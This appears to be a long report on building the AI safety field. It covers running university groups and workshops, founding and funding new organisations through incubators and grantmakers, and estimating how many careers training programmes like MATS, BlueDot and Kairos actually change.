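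Near the end of term, the Harvard and MIT groups held two retreats for a total of 85 people, with guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisers also introduced their keenest and most skilled members to professionals individually. Georgia Tech's leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations with newcomers each week, and think most groups should have more of them. After one dinner with an organiser, a student named Parv joined the team. He later did the Astra Fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, which tests what AI models can do.

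More than 15 members of the Georgia Tech group went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs that year. The organisers say nearly all of their most successful members had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so some of them might have entered the field without the group.

### When the organisers graduate

Harvard and MIT's busy autumn took more than a dozen organisers, each working over ten hours a week and some nearly full-time. All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the subject. Few student clubs can replace a team like that when its members graduate.

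80,000 Hours warns that groups like Harvard's can easily fall apart without strong organisers. Harvard's group has survived so far. The Harvard Crimson reported in 2023 that it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) reported that a donor was paying for its office and operations, though the university had not yet officially recognised it. Gabriel Wu became director after earlier organisers graduated. The group, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), held another workshop with MIT's group in March 2026. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, over a hundred people apply to the fellowship each semester and about half get in.

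A group could still collapse if its leaders graduate in May and nobody has taken over by September. It would miss the weeks when students join clubs, start late with whoever is left, lose more of them than usual, and have few people who could lead a reading group the next year. MIT's group had some of these problems in autumn 2022. It started later than Harvard's and met in scattered classrooms because it had no office, and many more of its members dropped out. The organisers weren't sure why, and wondered whether MIT students just disliked reading groups.

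Finding successors is hard, and a student group that does well at producing researchers can run out of organisers as a result. A former Oxford organiser explains in *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* that the group had recruited technical students who wanted to do research and found it cooler and higher-status than organising. The organiser took charge because nobody else seemed willing, was stressed all year, and puts the next handover's success down to luck. At UBC, only one person from the first term's course wanted to lead a group in the second.

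Lucy and Josh advise sounding out likely successors individually and getting everyone to write down how their job works before the year ends. Georgia Tech gives prospective organisers a two-week trial, then pairs new organisers with experienced ones for regular conversations. These precautions are sensible, but current leaders have to make time for them in their last and busiest months.

### Help from Kairos

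Coefficient Giving used to fund student organisers directly. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos announced that it would take over this funding and combine it with mentoring. Mentors have usually run a group for at least a year. They speak to a new organiser for an hour a week for three weeks, then every month or two. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100.

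Kairos now has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years' work across all its programmes, and is hiring a team for student groups. It wants to pay regional organisers to serve several groups each, start groups at more top universities, and let organisers learn by spending time with other groups. Kairos used to estimate that students would take one to three years to become useful, and worried that this would be too long if AI advanced quickly. It now says its most promising participants take five to nine months. That is Kairos's own assessment of a select few, and shouldn't be taken as typical.

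University AI safety groups have room to expand. A team that Kairos funds to find new student founders counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Vy Tran, a member of the Generator Residency (a summer programme for generalists), has been working out how to place experienced organisers full-time with promising groups.

A paid regional organiser would not graduate, so handovers would be easier. But an outsider may struggle to book rooms or meet students, and the students may stop thinking of the group as theirs. The Oxford organiser inherited a plan from the previous year and thinks building something of their own would have been more motivating.

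Paying organisers can also look bad. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a former president of Columbia's effective altruism group calls the pay for that job outrageous, says it did not make them take the role more seriously, and suggests paying according to need or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. This is a good argument against large payments to students who would volunteer anyway, but a weaker one against hiring a graduate full-time.

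### A three-day workshop for thirty people

Kairos expected to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. An organiser has to start by deciding what a workshop should change for its participants. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for Experienced Professionals* is a good model. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, who were also in the Generator Residency, designed the workshop for people with successful careers in other fields who already knew something about AI safety. They thought such people usually had useful skills but often lacked contacts, couldn't see where they would fit, or worried about the financial risk of switching.

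That purpose determined who attended. Applicants needed to be able to explain their concerns about AI and show that they were good at their current jobs. Over 700 people applied. Jacob says in *Lateral Workshop Applications* that the organisers added places but still rejected most applicants, including some they had wanted to accept, and that they gave priority to people they thought they could help more. An organiser also has to invite professionals for the participants to meet. Ten would be reasonable for a group of thirty, preferably people who do the jobs participants are considering.

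A venue outside town keeps everyone together, but busy guests are more likely to come to one near their offices. Lateral was held in Berkeley over a September weekend, with travel, food and accommodation paid for. For the event itself, Lucy and Josh recommend name tags, signs and removing some of the chairs, because people who sit down tend to stay put. They also recommend testing the equipment, because they once lost 10 to 15 minutes of an event to problems with a remote speaker's sound.

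The programme should suit how much participants already know. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) describes a 67-person retreat in Berlin where organisers put up an empty timetable and participants filled it with their own sessions. Newcomers would probably find that difficult. *Context Week* (BlueDot Impact, 2026) describes a more structured four-day programme in which 24 people read primary sources, argued for assigned positions, and wrote memos about their career options and next steps. A three-day version could use Friday for introductions and an overview of the field, Saturday for discussion, and Sunday for writing plans.

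One-to-one meetings need space in the timetable. If 30 participants each have four half-hour meetings with the ten guests, that makes 120 meetings, or six hours for each guest. Asking participants beforehand whom they want to meet helps avoid wasting that time. Participants also need time off. In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8 (2026) describes thinking and talking for almost every minute from 10 a.m. to 5 a.m. at the Harvard and MIT workshop, and then getting ill.

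Somebody should contact every participant within a couple of weeks, ideally about the plan they wrote on the last day. Lateral promised online sessions and regular check-ins. A second message is useful once the excitement has worn off. Four months after the Berlin retreat, 36 participants answered a survey. Seven said the retreat had influenced which area they chose to work in, and one had left a job to move into AI safety.

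Organisers seldom publish what a workshop costs, so the budget below is illustrative. Only the salary is based on published figures, using the middle of the $105,000 to $145,000 range that Kairos offers generalists outside the most expensive cities.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 30 participants at $400 | $12,000 |
| Accommodation | 30 participants for 3 nights at $150 | $13,500 |
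| Venue | 3 days at $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Food | 9 meals for 40 people at $25 | $9,000 |
| Staff | 8 weeks of one person's time at $125,000 a year | $19,200 |
| Contingency | About 10% | $6,300 |
| **Total** | | **$69,000** |

This comes to $2,300 per participant, not counting the guests' time. A workshop for local students who slept at home would cost about $41,000. Reading groups are far cheaper. UBC paid C$10 to C$13 per meal, so feeding eight people for seven weeks would cost at most about C$730.

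### What different events are for

The Global Challenges Project runs short workshops for people who know about AI safety but have not yet committed to working on it. Kairos took the project over in 2026 and calls such workshops the best way it knows to move these people into full-time work. Kairos runs the workshops and pitches them to funders, so its opinion needs checking against what participants do afterwards. Lucy and Josh went to one in May 2024, started the UBC group as a result, and later moved on to direct work.

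The Curve needs a different guest list because its purpose is to get people who disagree about AI to talk to each other. Attendees quoted in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* describe conservative policy experts, labour leaders, safety researchers and staff from AI companies discussing the same problems. They plainly enjoyed it, but a better measure of the conference's success is whether they understood their opponents better or worked with them later.

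Putting opponents on a stage doesn't guarantee a useful conversation. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest* argues that debaters worry about how they look to the audience, which stops them admitting mistakes. Its author tried firmer moderation in two debates at The Curve, including one between Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society more slowly.

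FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, mainly connects people who already do relevant work. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 researchers, policymakers and practitioners at the March event. FAR.AI held its July workshop in Seoul alongside a major machine learning conference, which let academics already in town meet safety researchers. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports nearly 200 attendees. kyungeunlim, in *My First AI Safety Workshop*, found the London talks a quick survey of the field but got more from two days of one-to-one conversations. New collaborations would be a better sign of success for these workshops than career changes, since many guests already have relevant jobs.

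For another Generator Residency event, Chanden Climaco and Saul Munn invited 40 champion debaters to Berkeley for a weekend in August 2026 to hear from staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Coefficient Giving, among others. The organisers openly hoped to persuade the debaters, and encouraged employers who wanted to hire them to get in touch. Debaters should be good at finding holes in an argument, but a strong critic among the speakers would have allowed a fairer test of the case they heard. Neither this event nor Lateral seems to have published any results. Lateral received 700 applications, which shows that many professionals are interested, but not that a weekend helps them change jobs.

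### Are events a safer bet than books and videos?

Bergal thinks a workshop can change people's careers without being exceptional, while most books and videos reach few people. If this is right, a competent organiser with no special talent for writing should probably run a workshop.

She bases her view on her team's experience funding such projects, its surveys, and the stories of people in the field. She suggests that meeting others at a similar stage makes a career change feel possible, but says she is speculating from anecdotes. In one, Max Nadeau, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, says that going to a small workshop in 2022 was extremely random and greatly accelerated his career.

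However, books also played a large part in the same stories. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, was given *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. Ryan Kidd ranks *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, above the workshop that brought him to Berkeley from Australia. People may credit an event for a decision that a book made possible years earlier. In Coefficient Giving's survey, many more people named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing than named the Global Challenges Project. This doesn't refute Bergal, who agrees that the best content is extremely influential. But the survey covered people who ended up in the field, so we can't use it to count the workshops that achieved nothing or the blogs that nobody read.

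A fairer test would compare how many people ordinary workshops and ordinary blogs bring into the field per hour of their creators' time. Bergal's advice would look weaker if small blogs did about as well, or if applicants who narrowly missed a workshop found safety jobs as often as those who attended. Lateral's organisers could try the second comparison, since they turned away some strong candidates for lack of space. For now, Bergal's advice is a reasonable guess from someone who has seen many projects, though her team also funds many of the events.

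### What goes wrong

The Columbia organiser argues that retreats can persuade people too easily because newcomers are far from home, surrounded by confident people who know more about the subject, and have no time to look up counterarguments. Newcomers also win approval by agreeing and feel uncomfortable disagreeing. The organiser came home from one such retreat convinced that AI safety should come first, but felt duped months later. The organiser had also repeated the pattern with students, pushing those who chose AI safety towards conferences and workshops and not following up with the others.

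This was an effective altruism group, and the author admits to probably overestimating how much organisers influence people. But the argument doesn't depend on AI risk being exaggerated, because people can be pressured into believing something true. The argument also casts doubt on a common measure of success. The Harvard and MIT organisers considered their 2022 retreats unusually effective partly because several participants left much more likely to pursue safety careers. A retreat that worked by social pressure would get the same result. Asking participants again months later would help to distinguish social pressure from persuasion by argument, as would giving them time to read critics during the event.

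edwardf8, a student at Carnegie Mellon, felt some of this pressure in 2026. He wanted an academic career and had not expected so much pushback, but other participants thought AI might soon automate research and questioned how much impact he would have. He noticed that only one of Saturday's talks came from academia. Afterwards he felt alone for several days, and heard that others who go to these workshops feel the same. He still plans to go to graduate school, and thinks the arguments made him examine his views more carefully. Organisers could reasonably count that as a success, even though he did not change his plans.

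Recruiting through friends makes a group close but can also make it insular. The Harvard and MIT organisers suspected that MIT's members dropped out more partly because fewer of them had joined with friends. But students outside the members' friendship circles may never hear about the group, or may arrive to find that everyone already knows each other. Welcoming everyone can shift a group's focus. UBC's group included people worried about bias and deepfakes as well as extinction, and most members wanted to discuss present-day harms rather than the catastrophic ones its founders had meant to concentrate on.

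Interest often fades when people have no next step. At UBC, participants rated their intention to pursue a career reducing catastrophic AI risks at 3.41 out of 5 at the start of the course and 3.69 at the end. Only 16 people answered the second time, compared with 22 the first, so the rise could mean that the less interested had left. Two people came to a one-day project sprint, which the founders had scheduled for the week before final exams and run without mentoring.

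Bad first impressions are harder to study, because people who are put off don't fill in surveys. 80,000 Hours thinks few people give up on AI safety after one poor introduction, but says the most capable may be the easiest to discourage, since they have high standards and other good options. Georgia Tech's organisers therefore worry about typos, broken QR codes and food that doesn't arrive. They may worry too much, but these mistakes are easy to avoid.

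## Starting a new project or organisation

Someone who has run a group or a workshop has probably noticed things the field lacks. Turning one of them into a project takes roughly the same steps whether the result is a weekend course or a new institute. The founder finds a gap, writes a one-page plan, runs a small pilot, raises money, hires, and then decides whether to grow, merge or stop. Each step takes more resources than the last and is harder to undo, so the founder should have better evidence before taking it.

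### From a gap to a pilot

A gap is worth pursuing when particular people have tried to get something and failed, not just when the field seems to need more of it. The founder should talk to perhaps ten people who would use the project, and to anyone who has tried it before, since a gap sometimes exists because an earlier attempt went badly. *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, also strongly recommends talking to whoever is already working on the problem. An existing organisation may have expertise, contacts or a reputation that a new one would take years to acquire. In that case the founder can propose a new team there, and Coefficient Giving welcomes those proposals too.

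A founder is ready to write a plan once she can name the people the project is for and explain why nobody else is likely to help them. Kidd's essay *AI safety undervalues founders* suggests circulating a one-page pitch among friends, forums and Slack groups. A page is enough to state who will take part, what should change for them, how the project will achieve that and what the pilot will cost. It should also name a result that would make the founder give up, because it is hard to choose one honestly after the pilot, when friends have helped and everyone is attached to the idea. She should write the page herself, since Coefficient Giving automatically filters out Tailwind submissions that its systems identify as AI-generated.

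The pilot can begin when a few well-informed readers have failed to find a fatal flaw and several people have agreed to take part, which is better evidence than praise. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes the launch of a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to found safety organisations. The team had just received funding and had not yet designed the programme. They advertised it everywhere they could and got five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. Then they emailed people who seemed suitable, and within days they had 30 participants and were turning good candidates away.

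That was a small test of demand, and the team learned how to recruit. The account dates from the day before the first event, so it can't show whether anyone found a co-founder. To learn much about whether the idea works, a founder needs to run the pilot to the end and speak to participants again some weeks later.

### Money and first hires

Before asking for a large grant, a founder should have a pilot that most participants finished, a few people who plausibly did something because of it, and a budget based on what it cost. Smaller grants can pay for the pilot itself. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, BlueDot Impact makes fast grants to new projects, and Manifund, a platform where everything is public, can make a grant within days. The Long-Term Future Fund gives between $5,000 and $200,000, but is in a transitional period and may be slow.

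People starting a larger fieldbuilding project usually seek funding through Coefficient Giving's capacity-building call. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, published when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, invites individuals and organisations to apply at any time, for part-time or full-time work. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) was still advertising the funding to the university's scientists in March.

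Project Tailwind offers more, with pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million that pay for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million cover the next 18 to 36 months, and some later grants could exceed $200 million. Applicants don't need a legal entity until the seed stage, when they need either one or a fiscal sponsor, which is a charity that receives and administers money on a project's behalf. Tailwind wants founders who will try to reduce catastrophic risk directly, so a new course or student network probably fits the capacity-building call better.

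Plenty of money is available, but it is slow to reach projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment piece for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but have very few people to vet proposals. The money could also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the field's main funders have much of their wealth tied up in AI. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. A founder with a two-year grant should therefore know what she would cut if nobody renewed it.

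A first hire makes sense when the founder has recurring tasks that they do badly or have no time for, and enough money to pay someone for at least a year. A paid trial on real work is more informative than an interview. Potential co-founders can do a similar trial at BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week*, where pairs of friends or colleagues spend five days in San Francisco working on a problem without leaving their jobs. BlueDot points out that this is much less to ask of a friend than founding an organisation.

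Expanding a project makes sense when it has more suitable applicants than places and its results have held up for at least two rounds. Merging is better if another organisation serves the same people, or if the founder runs the programme well but struggles with administration such as payroll. Stopping makes sense if the pilot produces the result the founder decided in advance would make her give up, or if nobody wants to run the project any more. Small grants can make it harder to decide to stop, because they may cover the rent for another six months but not the work itself.

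### How MATS and Kairos grew

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had been trialling MATS for six weeks when *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) announced it on 5 December. The trial relied on one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

Open Philanthropy funded SERI MATS one cohort at a time, so it could have stopped after any of them. In November 2021 it gave $195,000 for a two-month programme. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records a grant of $1,008,127 in April 2022 for the second cohort. That November, Open Philanthropy gave $2,047,268 for the third cohort and another $1,538,000 through a different charity. Its support for a single cohort had grown about eighteenfold in a year.

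The students also put off much of the administration. All these grants went through two existing charities, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and AI Safety Support, and MATS became independent of the Stanford initiative only by summer 2023, according to the online Longterm Wiki. Kidd says in a comment on his essay that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of them for winter 2026. A new programme usually has to build demand before it can turn people away. BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a podcast interview with Kidd, reports that MATS grew from 15 scholars to 175 fellows, presumably leaving out the five-person first cohort, and that it plans to grow tenfold again.

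Kairos started in mid-2024 with university groups and then took over SPAR, which has grown fivefold since. Kairos still had only three staff in January 2026 because it chose programmes that are cheap to expand.

In February 2026 Kairos changed its strategy because it was more confident that it could run ambitious projects, more money was available, and it had come to think that the field had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. It added the Global Challenges Project's workshops and the Generator Residency. By about September it had its two-year, $50 million grant, 12 staff and ten open roles, and it aims to have 18 staff by the end of the year.

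Kairos had reasonable evidence for growing. Its programmes were filling up, and a quick review had found around 80 past participants in full-time jobs at what it considers core safety organisations, though it is less sure how many would have got there anyway. But growing from 3 people to 18 within a year means that most of its staff and most of its projects will be new at the same time. The grant comes to $25 million a year, or about $1.4 million for each of 18 employees. That is a lot for a small team to spend well, even though much of it presumably pays for grants, travel and computing power.

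The grant is also weaker evidence for the plan than its size suggests. Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving for pushing it to be ambitious and for substantially shaping the strategy, so Coefficient Giving was partly funding its own ideas.

### Why AI Safety Support stopped

AI Safety Support, one of the charities that had handled MATS's money, also ran a fieldbuilding project of the same name. The project gave newcomers someone friendly to talk to and offered a newsletter, free health coaching and a much-used page of links. In *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, the project's founder, JJ, announced that it would pause indefinitely, but the charity kept supporting other people's projects.

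JJ gave burnout and lack of funds as the reasons. The project had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on a grant. By then JJ no longer wanted the money, because even with full funding he did not want to be in charge the next time the project had to fundraise. A commenter who knew the project thought lack of funding was the only cause.

A few days after the announcement, JJ learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was short of money. The fund would already have rejected the project if it hadn't met the usual standard. A few weeks earlier, a donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back because they assumed the fund's silence meant it had concerns. If JJ had known the real reason, he could have told the donor, so he asked funders for better communication more than for faster decisions.

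The fund might tell this story differently. Either way, a founder can partly protect herself by asking a slow funder whether the problem is the proposal or the budget, and by telling other donors the answer. It also helps to have someone else who could take over. Users praised AI Safety Support warmly, and a volunteer group, AI Safety Quest, was already taking on some of its work, but JJ could only say that someone else might reopen it one day.

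### What incubators offer

An incubator helps founders through the early steps, and Catalyze Impact runs one focused on technical research organisations. The programme matches people with co-founders (described in Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open*). Catalyze Impact took eleven organisations through its London pilot in the winter of 2024/25, and reports that a number of them had raised some initial money.

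Halcyon Futures is a non-profit and a venture capital firm. Its founder, Mike McCormick, says in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that it helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies in two years, which went on to raise over $300 million. Constellation has replaced its incubator with a Founders Residency, whose next round runs from January to July 2027. Kairos Labs is due to open in early 2027.

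| Incubator | What founders get | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Co-founder matching, mentors, introductions to donors and investors, a stipend on request | A research proposal with a clear path to impact and room to grow, which a panel of experts finds promising |
| Halcyon Futures | Grants, career advice, help with setting up | A record of leadership, usually in another field |
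| Constellation Founders Residency | Six months of desks for up to four people, a staff adviser, introductions to funders; no grant, and no equity taken | A plan already tested with experts, references, and at least three days a week in Berkeley |
| Kairos Labs (planned) | Hands-on support and strategic advice | Strong commitment to the mission and knowledge of the field, especially for non-technical projects |
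| BlueDot's Incubator Week | Five days with expenses paid, and up to $200,000 within two weeks for a successful pitch | A potential co-founder, relevant background, and readiness to leave a job if the week goes well |

Catalyze Impact's criteria come from its proposal for the pilot, *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, and may have changed since. The proposal also included workshops on fundraising and hiring, and assignments for potential co-founders to test whether they could work together. The donors Catalyze introduces to founders may give fairly small amounts. Its *AI safety seed funding network* is open to anyone able to give $15,000 a year, so a founder might need several such donors to pay one salary.

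The best programme for a founder depends on how far along they are. Someone with neither a co-founder nor a settled idea would get more from Catalyze than from Constellation. Constellation's earlier incubator accepted people who were still exploring ideas, but its residency directs them to the Astra Fellowship. Constellation expects most of the residency's three to six teams to have funding already, although it can introduce the others to funders who give $250,000 or more.

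None of these programmes has shown how its founders would have done without it. BlueDot says that 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from other sources. That is impressive for a five-day course, but the programme selects people who were already close to founding something. Halcyon's $300 million is hard to interpret for the same reason, since McCormick looks for people who are already accomplished. A few large companies could also account for most of that total.

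### Does AI safety undervalue founders?

In a November 2025 essay written with ChatGPT, Kidd argued that the field gives founders and fieldbuilders too little credit compared with researchers. He acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest, since he is both a founder and a fieldbuilder, and said much of the essay was hot takes with less support than he would like.

Kidd thinks that researchers tend to get more status, better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers, so ambitious newcomers do research. Even admired founders mostly run research organisations. He also thinks temperament makes founding harder, because people who worry about AI catastrophe are often sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, whereas founders have to charm investors and release things before they are ready. He says some grantmakers have also deliberately held back the growth of young organisations.

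Kidd's main evidence of a shortage comes from MATS. Mentor applications are growing by 50% a year and fellow applications even faster, but the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. At that rate the field would be about six times larger in eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times larger by then, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. His figures suggest that something is stopping applicants from becoming researchers. That could be a lack of founders, but it could also be a lack of money, mentors or managers. He gives no figures on pay or office access.

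Some of what he asked for has since happened. He wanted funders to invite proposals for new organisations and give examples of what they want, and Coefficient Giving did this with Project Tailwind in September 2026. MATS now has a track for founders and fieldbuilders. The complaint about funding is therefore weaker now, though a grant scheme won't necessarily change whom people admire.

Oliver Habryka, who had criticised MATS's selection in the same discussion, made the most substantial reply. He wants many more people to start organisations, but cares a great deal about which people do. The founder of an ordinary company finds out that a product is bad when customers leave, whereas a safety charity can please its funders for years while achieving nothing. Habryka concludes that founders need their own well-tested view of the problem so that they can recognise when they are going wrong. He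 thinks they should demonstrate that view by writing in public, or at least spend a long time learning from someone who has.

Without that, Habryka expects founders to drift towards whoever will pay. His example is a start-up that builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training AI models, and sells them to the big AI companies as something vaguely related to safety. He guesses that this makes things worse, though he isn't confident.

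Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly and welcomed more public pitches, but did not think this required forum posts or original research. He knew of only two start-ups of the kind Habryka described that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with roughly 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that this kind of business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. A new count would now help test his prediction.

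Habryka is right about the missing feedback. Grantmakers are a poor substitute for customers, since they see a project only a few times a year and may have helped to design it. Public writing is a reasonable check because strangers can find the mistakes, but it favours people who write well. Another commenter asked how to recognise good strategic thinking, and the field has no agreed answer. A fieldbuilder's careful account of a pilot, including what went wrong, may be better evidence of such thinking than an essay on the future of AI.

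A different objection is that safety founders ought to avoid risk. Investors like bold founders because an investor can't lose more than the amount invested. Suppose a venture is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. An investor who stakes one unit and earns one for each unit of good done will gain 10 or lose 1, for an average gain of 4.5. The world bears all of the harm, so its average gain is zero. A commenter on Kidd's essay argued that AI safety founders should think about risk from the world's perspective, because the possible harm from their work is as unlimited as the possible good. The commenter also cited the unilateralist's curse. If ten people consider the same risky project and nine decide against it, the most optimistic one may go ahead anyway, so bad projects happen more often than the group's average judgement would suggest.

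Kidd answered that most safety start-ups would find it hard to do serious harm, because the whole economy already puts so much effort into making AI more powerful. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group, and perhaps for Mechanize and Calaveras. He added that even if founders should be cautious, the field could do more for the few capable founders it has.

Kidd's answer seems right for most fieldbuilding projects at the pilot stage, when a bad reading group, for example, wastes only some evenings and a little money. It is less convincing for an organisation that trains hundreds of people a year or speaks for the field in public. A founder can guard against the unilateralist's curse by asking who else has considered the project and why they decided against it.

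## Measuring whether a programme changed anyone's career

A founder who has decided what would make her stop still has to find out whether it has happened. Most training programmes look up their former participants and count how many work in AI safety. This count is useful, but it nearly always overstates the programme's effect.

### Why alumni counts run high

Competitive programmes choose people who would probably do well anyway. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) highlights this figure from an audit of 17 programmes. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of them. She argues that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have found another way in, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and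 reporting that as the programme's effect.

Several programmes can also claim the same success. MATS lists Apollo Research among the organisations its fellows have founded. AI Safety Camp's organisers credit their own alumni with two Apollo founders and four Apollo jobs, according to an assessment of the camp by Holton and Yagudin (2024) of the research firm Arb. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Bergal that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, but he also credits personal grants, starting capital from donors, and people who urged him to try. If Apollo needed both MATS and the grants, MATS and the grantmaker can each truthfully say that Apollo depended on them, and a donor who added up their reports would count it twice.

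Timing also makes a programme's effect hard to isolate. Someone who took a course early in 2022 and had a safety job by 2024 may have been responding to ChatGPT, which came out in between, rather than to the course. When a field is growing, almost any programme's alumni will look more successful each year.

### The calculation

The basic formula for a programme's counterfactual impact is:

extra careers = participants × (placement rate with the programme − placement rate without it)

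Organisers can observe what share of participants go on to work in AI safety, but not what share would have done so without the programme. To estimate the second figure, they need a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. The applicants they narrowly rejected are usually the best such group available.

Suppose a fellowship costs $1 million and has 100 participants (all numbers here are invented). Eighteen months later, 40 of them work in AI safety, and so do 25% of the narrowly rejected applicants. The fellowship has produced 100 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 15 extra careers, at about $67,000 each. Dividing the cost by all 40 would have given $25,000 per career.

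Chance makes the result less exact than it looks. If the comparison group also has 100 people, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points. The cost per extra career could then be from about $36,000 to $450,000. With 30 people in each group, the interval would run from −8 to 38 points, and the organisers could not rule out that the programme had no effect.

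The formula also counts every job as a gain to the field. Thomas-Walters points out that this is right only if the employer could not have hired somebody equally good. If employers could have filled 5 of the 15 posts just as well with other people, the field gains 10 people and the cost per person rises to $100,000. The only organisation she found that comes close to addressing this is 80,000 Hours, which reports 15 headhunting cases in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

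On the other hand, the formula leaves out the benefit of people entering the field sooner than they otherwise would have. If the 25 participants who would have found safety jobs anyway each started six months earlier, the field would gain 12.5 years of work. Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to speed people up, not to be the sole reason anyone gets hired. That is a reasonable goal, but it needs its own measurement, because a placement rate counts a career that began six months early the same as one that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

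### What Coefficient Giving's surveys can tell us

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people about what had shaped their careers, partly to evaluate its own grants. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and fieldbuilding organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. In one section, Coefficient Giving asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current path. They could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity.

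In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

| Influence | People who named it, out of 329 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
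| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Global Challenges Project | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the fieldbuilding organisations the survey asked about. She also notes that respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. Her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data. The survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and MATS was tiny for most of that period, so its low figure is weak evidence of its effect now.

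The survey reached only people who had stayed in or near the field, so it can't show what share of university group members did so. The 82 people who named a university group might have come from groups with 500 members in total or 5,000. Someone can also name an influence among their top four even if it didn't change the outcome. Kidd gave Bergal a list of seven influences, and he might well have ended up in AI safety if any one of them had been missing.

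The survey is still good evidence that university groups and 80,000 Hours played a part in many safety careers. A grantmaker who didn't know where people in the field come from would learn a lot from it. But we can't get either of the rates in the formula from it.

### What BlueDot, MATS and Kairos count

Each organisation has its own way of finding alumni and its own idea of success.

| Alumni | What the organisation found | How it looked | What it says about who would have come anyway |
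|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 alignment course | 123 of 342 in roughly full-time safety work | Online search and a survey | 20 would not be in the field without the course |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort at AI safety organisations | Voluntary survey, 123 replies | Alumni's own opinions only |
| All Kairos programmes | Around 80 in full-time jobs at core safety organisations | Automated search, then a check by hand | Kairos takes credit for a large fraction but gives no number |

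BlueDot's best-known figure is much larger than any of these. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. If both figures used the same definition, around nine in ten people in AI safety would be BlueDot alumni, which is not believable.

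The definitions almost certainly differ. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs". Those could include biosecurity jobs, which McAleese did not count. BlueDot Impact also says that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of the graduates at Anthropic and Google DeepMind may not be on safety teams, and a few may do capabilities work.

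McAleese's estimate is probably also too low, because commenters named organisations he had not come across and the field has since grown. BlueDot now says on its home page that a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. If the true number were 3,000, 1,000 alumni would be a third of the field, which is high but not absurd for a free course that many people take as they enter the field, or sometimes after they have started working in it. Most likely, "high-impact jobs" became "AI safety roles" as the figure passed between organisations.

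BlueDot's current claim, that 25% of graduates get impactful roles within six months, has similar problems. Thomas-Walters objects that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates the figure covers, or explain its method. If the figure applied to all 10,000 people BlueDot has trained, it would mean 2,500 placements in a field of a few thousand people. So either "graduates" means a much smaller group, or many of the impactful roles are outside AI safety.

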